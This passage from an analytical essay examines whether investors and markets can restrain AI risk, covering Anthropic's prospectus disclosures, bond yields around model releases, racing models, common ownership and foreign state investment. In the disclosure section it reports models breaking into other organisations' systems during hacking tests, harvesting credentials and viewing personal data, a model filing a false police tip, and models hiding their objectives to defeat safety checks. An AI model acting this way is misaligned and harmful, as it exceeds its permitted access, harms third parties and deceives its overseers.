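Refusing to invest early can backfire if a less careful investor takes the place and the influence that comes with it. Tallinn has expressed mixed feelings about his investment, which supported a safety-minded company but also added another competitor. The risk of losing influence is smaller for someone who would have had none, as was true of Wei Dai when he turned down his early stake. The main difficulty is that refusal could have stopped a company only when few people knew whether the company would matter. By the time everyone knew, it had plenty of other offers.

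Suppliers are now the hardest of Anthropic's backers to replace. From early 2027, SpaceX can cancel its contracts with Anthropic at 90 days' notice, withdrawing computing that Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month for. SpaceX would lose that income, but it develops competing models, so it might cancel for reasons unrelated to safety.

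## Do share prices and disclosures reveal the dangers of AI?

Investors who want to fund only careful AI developers first have to find out which ones are careful. American law makes companies that sell shares to the public describe their risks, and in theory investors then pay less for the shares of a reckless company. This works fairly well for risks such as lawsuits and lost customers, but badly for catastrophes.

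### What the law makes companies disclose

Congress passed the first federal securities laws after the crash of 1929. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose whatever a reasonable investor would probably consider important, which lawyers call material information. Its prospectus must have a section on risk factors, the main things that could make the shares a bad investment. Once listed, the company also files annual and quarterly reports and discloses certain major events within days on Form 8-K.

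The SEC does not vouch for companies' disclosures, and Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. Companies tell the truth largely because securities law lets buyers sue them over a material error or omission. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares at the public offering could recover at most the $83 they paid for each share, while a bystander injured by a danger the company failed to disclose could not sue under that law.

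Many harms to the public are also too small to be material. In July 2026 an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation, according to Philadelphia police officials cited in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A false tip could ruin an innocent person's life without affecting Anthropic's revenue. At the US government's value of $13 million a life, an accident that killed five people would cause about $65 million of harm, or about 0.1% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Size alone probably wouldn't make the accident material, although the publicity might.

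### Anthropic's risk factors

Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public.

The length of a company's risk disclosure is a poor measure of how dangerous the company is, since a candid company, or one with cautious lawyers, will write more. Anthropic listed its candour as a risk, telling investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*.

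The most widely quoted warning is that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic attributes this concern to people both inside and outside the company. Mowshowitz complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thinks it played down the danger to sound like a normal business.

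Anthropic's staff have been blunter about the dangers of AI than the warnings journalists have quoted from its prospectus, which give no probability of human extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher quit in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed with the warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%, The State of AI reported. Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

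Investors can't use a general warning to tell AI developers apart if every developer's lawyers would include it. Suppose an investor thinks half of all developers are careless. If careful and careless developers all print the same warning, the investor should still think there is a 50% chance that any one of them is careless. But if 60% of careless developers and 20% of careful ones have a certain kind of accident, learning that a developer has had one should raise the investor's estimate for that developer to 75%.

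Some of Anthropic's disclosures are specific enough to be useful in this way. Mills reported that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

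The company also admits that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them. It says its most capable models could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that its models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result".

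I find these admissions credible because they make the company look worse.

Investors can still learn little from the fact that four models broke into other systems, though, unless they know how many tests Anthropic ran and how its competitors' models did. The UK AI Security Institute's count of unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 tests is easier to interpret because it includes the total number of tests.

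Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that this level of transparency is one of the great things about American capital markets. It does give buyers fair warning, which is the law's purpose. The warning evidently didn't deter them, since the shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Buyers may have thought the danger was small, or already known about it for years.

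### Proposals for better disclosure

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to publish a separate Public Risk Statement about how its products could harm the public. The statement would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have enough time and authority to overrule it. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, which records who was harmed and what remedies exist. He found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

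Such a statement could build on a duty Anthropic already has as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts but not the results. A company would need to trim his register before using it, because some entries concern other people's systems, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm older than Anthropic.

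Strauss and O'Reilly would rather extend the reports that companies already file. They want the SEC to define a material AI incident, with examples such as a major outage, a systemic model failure or an important change to safety guardrails. Companies would report incidents on Form 8-K and describe their AI risk management every year. Large private companies would have to report too, which matters because OpenAI can raise more than $100 billion without publishing a prospectus.

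Standard reports would make companies easier to compare. But Strauss and O'Reilly still define the duty to disclose by what matters to investors, so companies might not report a model that deceived its testers without affecting customers or earnings.

Companies can reasonably object that detailed reports would expose trade secrets. An account of how someone defeated a safeguard could also help the next attacker. A developer could avoid much of this problem by publishing how many serious incidents it had and how many attacks its safeguards stopped, without explaining how the safeguards work. The SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks, which Strauss and O'Reilly use as a model, similarly lets companies leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder their response.

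Another objection is that lawyers will meet any new requirement with boilerplate, which Mowshowitz says already makes up most of a prospectus. Numbers are harder to turn into boilerplate than warnings, but a developer could improve its numbers by looking less hard for incidents, so someone independent would have to check them.

Investors also have to read what companies publish. *Lazy Prices*, by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, found that American companies that changed the wording of their reports tended to have poor stock returns over the following months. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative about later returns. If investors had understood the changes immediately, share prices would have fallen when the reports came out.

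### What interest rates imply about AI

Prices might still reveal what investors collectively believe about AI, even if few of them read risk factors. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed looking at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. They argued that these rates should be high if people expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to make everyone rich or kill everyone.

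People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and even less if they expect to be dead by then. Either expectation means interest rates have to be higher to persuade people to save.

In symbols, suppose someone spends *c*₀ this year and *c*₁ next year, and *u*′(*c*) is the value to them of one more dollar of spending. Saving a dollar costs them *u*′(*c*₀) now. Next year it gives them 1 + *r* dollars, where *r* is the real interest rate. They discount this benefit by *ρ* for impatience and by *δ* for the chance that humanity goes extinct during the year. They will keep adjusting their savings until the cost and the benefit are equal:

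*u*′(*c*₀) = (1 + *r*)(1 − *ρ* − *δ*) *u*′(*c*₁)

Economists often assume that *u*′(*c*) = *c*^(−*γ*), where a higher *γ* means that extra money loses its value faster as people get richer. If spending grows at a rate *g*, the equation becomes approximately

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Take *ρ* as 1% and *γ* as 1.

| What people expect | Growth (*g*) | Extinction risk per year (*δ*) | Real interest rate |
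|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| AI speeds up growth | 11% | 0 | 12% |
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 2% | About 1% | About 4% |

An investor who shared Hubinger's view would therefore want roughly one percentage point more interest each year. Rapid growth affects interest rates much more, so a small change in expected growth could easily mask the effect of a serious fear of extinction.

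Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. AI's progress since then has made the first explanation harder to believe. In a June 2026 revision of their academic paper, first published as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they also show that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates.

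The formula may not account for who receives the gains from AI. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The table's formula gives a rate of 12% for the same growth. In the model, the gains go to people who own shares, while people who live on wages may expect to become poorer and so put money into safe bonds. Investors could therefore expect very fast growth even when interest rates are low.

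Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI will lead to wonderful products that nobody can buy yet, such as a treatment for ageing, people have a good reason to save for them.

### Bond yields around AI releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi tested whether news about AI affects interest rates. The July 2026 version lists 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured the yields on US government bonds (the interest a buyer earns at the current price) from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. They repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often similar results would occur by chance.

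Bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the model. Over the 15 days on either side of a release, changes this large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Over 30 days, the figure is 13%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

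Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether each release pointed to faster or slower AI progress than expected. They used Metaculus, a website where people forecast when general AI will arrive. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the typical forecast date moved closer, but didn't change significantly around the 13 where it moved further away.

This is the opposite of what the formula predicts if faster AI means faster growth or more danger. If the formula is taken literally, with *γ* equal to 2, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 percentage points for growth or 2.9 for the chance of an extreme outcome.

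Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's model. Another is that AI mainly enriches wealthy people, who save much of what they gain, which pushes interest rates down. Faster growth might also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, but the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the releases.

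Investors may become less afraid of extinction when a new model turns out to be harmless, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the price of ordinary bonds changed relative to that of inflation-protected bonds. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect their relative price.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release. When he counted open and closed releases together, the cumulative effect was hard to distinguish from zero. But Andrews and Farboodi say their results are similar when they add releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight in those years. The result seems to depend on which releases one counts.

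The study is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but weak evidence about what they expect from it. There were 30 releases in 38 months, so a typical trading day falls within more than two of the 61-day windows, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one release from the next. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't help much with governance, because bond yields give one figure for the whole economy, and no regulator or investor could use it to identify which developer was taking the risks.

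### Why extinction has no price

Sam Ro, who writes a newsletter for investors, argues in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’* (2026) that the risk of extinction alone is no reason to sell shares. Someone who sells and survives may miss out on profits, while someone who keeps their shares and dies has lost far more than money. This is sensible financial advice, but share prices are a poor guide to the danger because investors who follow it won't sell in response to that risk.

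A trader who expects AI to kill everyone has no financial reason to bet against AI shares, because she will lose money if she is wrong and won't be alive to collect if she is right. Her opinion therefore never affects the price.

The same problem applies to ordinary shareholders. Suppose there are two AI developers, Careful and Reckless. Reckless is working on a project that has a 10% chance of killing everyone but will otherwise make Reckless's shares worth $110. Careful's shares will be worth $100 if humanity survives. If we ignore interest and assume investors care only about the average return, today's prices are as follows.

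| Company | Value if humanity goes extinct (10%) | Value if it survives (90%) | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $0 | $100 | $90 |
| Reckless | $0 | $110 | $99 |

Reckless's shares cost 10% more than Careful's, exactly as they would if Reckless's project were safe. Careful's shareholders lose $10 a share because of another company's actions. Andrews and Farboodi state the general rule that the relative price of two assets paying out on the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value.

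The danger does lower the value of Reckless's own shares. If the company could drop the project and be worth $100 a share for certain, its shareholders would be $1 a share better off. But if the project made the shares worth $112 instead of $110, today's price would be $100.80, and dropping the project would lower it. A company maximising its share price would then accept a 10% chance of killing everyone for a 12% gain. Shareholders presumably also want to stay alive, but the share price doesn't reflect that.

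Extinction risk can lower the price of everything that pays out in the future, so Chow and colleagues looked for signs of it in interest rates. Someone who expects the world to end can profit by borrowing money and spending it beforehand. A ten-year loan of $100,000 at 5% would grow to about $163,000, which the borrower would never have to repay if extinction came first. Few people would take this bet, and banks limit how much each can borrow, so these borrowers are unlikely to move interest rates much.

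Prices can mislead in a different way when people survive a disaster. A worker who expects AI to take her job might buy AI shares as insurance, since they should do well if she loses her salary. If many workers did this, fear of AI would push AI shares up. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen discusses such hedging as a reason AI progress might raise share prices.

### Harms that share prices can register

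Markets are much better at pricing harms that cost a company money and leave investors alive to trade. Prediction markets' estimate of Anthropic's value fell by about 4% after news that the company's growth had slowed in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard getting a fact about a telescope wrong. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

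Share prices can be slow to reflect a physical danger, even an ordinary one. Boeing's shares reached a record high in March 2019, four months after the first 737 MAX crash killed 189 people. They fell only after a second crash later that month made the danger obvious, losing about 11% in two trading days.

Researchers usually measure such reactions with an event study. They estimate how much a share would have moved without the news, given the market's move that day, and treat the rest as its effect. If a share normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market, it would be expected to fall 3% on a day when the market falls 2%. If it falls 5% instead, the unexplained fall is 2%, or $30 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

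The most serious AI incidents of 2026 are hard to study in this way. OpenAI had no public share price when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic, whose shares have traded only since 19 November, had none when its models gained access to other organisations' systems. Andrews and Farboodi studied Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 around model releases and found mostly the same movements as they would expect around random dates, but a release is very different from an accident or a failed safety test.

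Even with more data, an event study would miss most incidents. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move by 4% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market. A single incident would have to lower the company's value by about 8%, or $120 billion, to stand out clearly. An incident that led to $5 billion in lawsuits would lower it by only 0.33%, and researchers would need almost 600 such incidents to detect the average effect.

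Prices also can't reflect a failed safety test that nobody outside the company knows about. The employees who ran the test would know, but insider trading law forbids them to sell their shares because of it.

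## Does shared ownership soften races between companies and between countries?

A developer that knows its next model is dangerous may still build it because it expects a competitor to do so anyway. Shared ownership might weaken that motive. Someone who owns equal parts of every AI developer has no financial reason to care which one wins, but would lose money if their rivalry ended in disaster.

### How a race erodes safety

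*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. It appeared twelve years before Bostrom proposed open global investment.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by taking risks.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
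3. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* is called enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *εse*/*μ*. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

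*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *μ* at 0.5 and enmity at 1, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. A third team raises it to 83%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Shareholding should also reduce it, at least between teams that care only about money. If two teams each own a fraction *k* of the other, each gets 1 − *k* from its own success and *k* from its rival's, so enmity falls from 1 to 1 − *k*/(1 − *k*). The table applies this formula to the model's three versions, with *μ* still at 0.5.

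| Each team's stake in the other | Enmity | Disaster if capabilities are unknown | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 13.4% | 0.85 | 70% | 82% | 80% |
| One-third | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Just under half | Nearly 0 | 0% | 67% | Nearly 0% |

Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, and stakes of that size would hardly change the outcome. If capabilities are unknown, each team would need to own about 43% of the other to eliminate the danger. The table also overstates the effect of Google's stake, because it assumes that each team owns part of the other. The stake gives Google less reason to mind if Anthropic wins, but Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google.

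When each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster stays high even if the teams barely care who wins. In this version, weaker teams take fewer precautions, so a strong team that slows down may lose to a less careful one. AI developers often cite this risk as a reason for staying in the race, and owning shares in the careless rival doesn't remove it.

In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. Shared owners could add to this danger by spreading information. *The effect of investor-driven information diffusion on excess comovement* (2026) cites research finding that investors with stakes in several companies pass private information between those companies. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners may learn things about its operations that help their competing products.

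Other models suggest instead that information about rivals helps firms hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If neither firm leads and they are not too far ahead of safety research, both can pause, and pausing would be easier if they counted the losses to society. Restraint in a model like this depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing, so hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

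In Gan's model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses all human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If someone chose one pace for all three to maximise their combined value, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. A single investor who owned and controlled all three would choose the slower pace.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, so these figures are an illustration rather than a forecast. But the reason for the gap seems to apply more widely. Each laboratory bears only a third of the danger its speed adds, and it gains customers from the other two by arriving first. A joint owner bears all of the danger to the three companies and gains nothing when one takes business from another.

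### Five firms and one investor

A smaller example shows what such an investor would want. Five firms of equal value each contribute 2 percentage points to a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all share values. A safeguard costs a firm 3% of its value and halves its contribution to the risk.

If no firm buys the safeguard, each is worth 0.90 of its risk-free value. If only one buys it, the chance of catastrophe falls to 9%, and that firm is worth 0.97 × 0.91 = 0.883. It has paid for a benefit that mostly goes to the other four. If all five buy the safeguard, each is worth 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.922.

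| Firms that act | Value of a firm that acts | Value of a firm that doesn't | Average value for an investor in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.883 | 0.910 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 0.912 | 0.940 | 0.917 |
| 5 | 0.922 | – | 0.922 |

Each firm is better off not buying the safeguard, whatever the others do. Even when four have bought it, the fifth firm's value would fall from 0.940 to 0.922 if it did the same. A voluntary agreement would therefore be fragile. The investor in all five, however, gains every time another firm buys the safeguard.

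This investor would support even one firm acting alone if it made up less than about 37% of the portfolio's value. An investor who also owned the rest of the stock market would accept a much larger loss at the firm. If the firm were 2% of her holdings and the catastrophe would destroy them all, she would let the firm lose up to 55% of its value for the same one-point reduction in risk.

But she may not have enough votes to get what she wants. With 10% of each firm, she would have to persuade other shareholders, and a founder with a majority of the votes could ignore them all. That founder probably has most of his wealth in one firm, so he cares about the 0.883 and cannot get the 0.922.

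Even an investor with full control would protect only what she owns. If the safeguard cost 6% of a firm's value, the result for all five would be 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893. She would reject it, because she gets 0.90 without it. The catastrophe might also kill millions of people who own no shares, but she doesn't count their losses. Gan's joint pace has the same limitation, since it maximises only the value of the laboratories.

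### What happened in other industries

Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold shares in competing companies. They have mostly studied whether it leads those companies to compete less. The best-known study is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, in which José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) found that fares rose on American airline routes where the competing airlines' owners came to overlap more. They estimated that common ownership made tickets on the average route 3% to 7% more expensive.

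Airlines with many shared owners might differ in other ways, so Azar and colleagues also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. The deal changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to air travel, and fares again rose with shared ownership.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) disputed the result. The airline study's measure of common ownership combines the owners' stakes with the airlines' market shares. Dennis and colleagues found that the link with fares came from the market shares rather than the stakes. The result also depended on assumptions about who controlled an airline during bankruptcy. Azar and colleagues have defended their findings, and economists remain divided.

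In *Common Ownership in America* (2021), Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson calculated how much a large American company would value a competitor's profits if it served its shareholders' whole portfolios. On average, it would have valued a dollar of the competitor's profit at about 20 cents in 1980 and almost 70 cents in 2017. They then tested whether breakfast cereal companies set prices as if they cared about one another's profits. The prices were more consistent with each company maximizing only its own profits.

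So shareholders' interests have changed a great deal, but the evidence that companies act on them is much weaker. Companies might do so without secret instructions, through the way they pay executives. Miguel Antón and colleagues found that executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance where competitors have more owners in common, and a manager with weaker incentives may compete less hard.

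Most of this research concerns prices, and higher prices alone would not make AI safer. Research on innovation is more relevant, but not reassuring. Antón and colleagues found that common ownership is associated with more innovation where companies can easily use one another's discoveries, and less where they mainly take one another's customers. AI developers do both, so a common owner might want them to share results and advance faster.

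### Who owns several AI developers

AI developers share many owners, including index funds and the suppliers that have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether this overlap affects a developer depends on which of its owners have the votes. Backus and colleagues' approach gives the weight a company puts on a rival's profits as

*w* = Σ *vᵢrᵢ* / Σ *vᵢoᵢ*

where owner *i* has a share *vᵢ* of the company's votes, *oᵢ* of its stock and *rᵢ* of the rival's stock. In the racing model, if the two companies' prizes are equal, enmity would be 1 − *w*.

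Suppose one fund owns 10% of both Meta and Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of Meta and, for simplicity, none of Alphabet, and all other shareholders are too small to matter. If every Meta share had one vote, the weight Meta would put on Alphabet's profits relative to its own would be 0.10 × 0.10 / (0.135 × 0.135 + 0.10 × 0.10), or about 35%. But Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes, which leaves the fund with about 4.5%, and the weight falls to 5%. Founder control therefore removes most of any softening effect common ownership might have had.

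The weight Anthropic puts on rivals' profits should be close to zero, since its founders control the general vote and presumably have most of their wealth in the company. Amazon and Google would probably like Anthropic to care about their profits, but all of their Anthropic stock is non-voting.

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic affect their incentives. If $100 of profit moves from Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude, Google loses $100 and recovers $13.40 through its shares. It recovers more in fees if the customer buys Claude through Google's cloud service, and still more if Anthropic runs the model on Google's chips. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through the big cloud marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg.

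Google's stake in Anthropic makes it less eager to take Anthropic's customers, but gives it no reason to want either company to slow down. Google profits when Anthropic grows, buys more computing and releases models that people use more. The same is true of Nvidia, which had $99 billion in equity investments by August 2026, according to The Information. Nvidia is close to being an investor in the whole industry, but it also sells chips to the competitors, and a race between them raises its sales. It may therefore gain more from a faster race than the investor in the five-firm example would.

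Amazon and Google have kept developing their own models as their stakes in Anthropic have grown. This doesn't prove that shared ownership has no effect, since nobody can observe what they would have done without the stakes, but any effect has been too small to see. Lichtenberg compares these stakes to Microsoft's purchase of non-voting Apple shares in 1997, which helped Apple survive. The two companies went on competing for decades.

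### When owners ask rivals to slow down

An investor with enough votes in every developer would also have to contend with American antitrust law. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an investor who arranged such an agreement could be liable too.

Under US antitrust law, a good cause doesn't excuse an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument and said that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court would presumably respond similarly to a group of shareholders who organised a pause in AI development.

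In November 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which own large stakes in competing coal companies. The states claim that the asset managers used these stakes to push the companies to mine less coal, partly in the name of the climate, and so raised energy prices. The asset managers deny it, and a federal judge let most of the case proceed in August 2025. If asset managers risk a lawsuit for asking coal companies to produce less, they are unlikely to ask AI developers to train fewer models.

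Antitrust law has a sensible purpose here, because owners who can agree to pause development can also agree to raise prices, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which they were doing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that sharing control of AI systems would reduce the pressure to race, but warns that companies could use the arrangement to collude.

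A shareholder can lawfully ask each company separately to adopt a published safety standard, provided that no company's promise depends on another's. But separate requests don't solve the five-firm problem. A firm that adopts the standard alone does worse, so each firm needs to know that the others will adopt it too.

The government could provide that assurance. Bostrom would let it waive antitrust enforcement for a single leading company, and the Defense Production Act already protects companies that join certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. Officials used the Act during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. It is less clear that the Act would cover an agreement to produce less.

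In September 2026 the five leading American developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence, the industry's main joint promise so far. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't address speed and includes no penalties. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by speeding up. In the model, making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit is lost because the laboratories respond by racing faster.

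### Could shares calm a rival country?

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to countries. If Chinese funds and officials could own part of an American AGI company, they would share in its profits and have some say in its decisions. He admits this is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their own projects at present, but thinks it might "at the margins, reduce their urgency or scale". Shared ownership might matter more if everyone became convinced that racing was extremely dangerous, because a rival already inclined to stop could then rely on the shared project.

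Part of his claim is that China would have stronger reasons to race against an American Manhattan Project than against private companies, because it would get no profits from the project. That comparison is hard to fault, but the important question is how much difference the profits would make.

A shareholder has no right to use the company's technology. The US government could forbid AGI Corp to sell its best systems abroad while using them for cyberattacks or weapons design. Bostrom concedes that China might pursue its own project for this reason even if it owned many shares and fully trusted America to respect them. Anthropic already withholds its products from mainland China and Hong Kong, and it recently blocked visitors there from using them, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026).

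In the racing model, the effect of shared ownership might be small. If China owned 20% of the American company, the most that Bostrom suggests for any one country, and cared only about money, its enmity would fall from 1 to 0.8. If half of what it hoped to gain by winning was security, the shares would replace only a tenth of the total gain, and its enmity would fall to 0.9. With two teams, unknown capabilities and *μ* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 69% in the first case and to 72% in the second. Both figures hold only if American enmity falls by the same amount, but China's purchase gives Americans no stake in a Chinese victory.

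Shared ownership may not easily overcome the fear of falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was lagging behind a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar idea with people playing a game. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and all players responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game with small stakes is only a rough guide to how governments behave, but the pattern is plausible.

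There is better evidence that financial ties reduce conflict in general. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke found that countries with more open capital markets were less likely to fight each other. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, and each confiscated the other's investments once the war began. A country that expects its foreign shares to be confiscated will give them little weight in a crisis, when Bostrom would most want them to matter.

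Bostrom also hopes that members of a rival country's elite will invest their own money and then argue for restraint. China's leaders seem wary of such influence. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Communist Party had barred senior officials' spouses and children from owning property abroad or shares in companies registered overseas.

### Which foreign funds have invested

Friendly governments already own parts of American AI developers. GIC, a state investment fund of Singapore, announced in February 2026 that it had led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round. It also co-led Anthropic's May round, which included Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi (GIC 2026). MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors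 in Anthropic's February round.

GIC invested more than $4.5 billion over three rounds and owned about 1% of Anthropic after the public offering, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026). If it holds ordinary voting stock, it casts about 0.7% of the general vote. The founders would outvote it even if it had ten times as many shares. Foreign investors in OpenAI have no vote on its directors.

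State funds also own shares in older technology companies. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including parts of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. It is the government investor most like the one in the five-firm example. It publishes its votes and has asked companies to manage the risks of AI responsibly, but its stakes are far too small for it to overrule a founder.

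Anthropic's public offering was less open to the world than it looked. DoNews reported that the company arranged for private investors to apply in much of Europe, Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada. CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that about 1,200 institutions asked for shares and more than half received none. Americans got most of the stock. European institutions got almost none, though they can buy it on the exchange at a higher price.

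Chinese institutions could not take part. According to Kommersant, which also cites Bloomberg, banks cited American rules on trade in defence technology when they refused orders from mainland China and Hong Kong. The banks had done the same when SpaceX went public. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms* (2026) reported that the exclusion went beyond SpaceX. A Chinese investor with a foreign brokerage account may still be able to buy a few shares from someone else, or own a little of Anthropic indirectly through Amazon or a Korean chip maker, but these stakes would be far smaller than the 20% that Bostrom imagined.

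So American companies and their banks have turned away investment from the country whose restraint would matter most. The countries that did invest were never likely to overtake the United States, and none of them appears to have scaled back its own programme because of its shares. Abu Dhabi continues to fund its own models, including the Falcon series, and to build enormous data centres, while Singapore still supports models for South-East Asian languages. These programmes mostly serve local needs that owning part of Anthropic would not meet.

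Foreign investment may even speed up the race. GIC and MGX bought new shares directly from Anthropic, which could spend the money on computing. If they had bought existing shares from other investors, they would have had the same stake in Anthropic's success without giving the company any money. Bostrom's argument supports buying existing shares better than buying new ones, but an early investor can usually get a large stake only by buying new shares.

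### Foreign owners of Chinese developers

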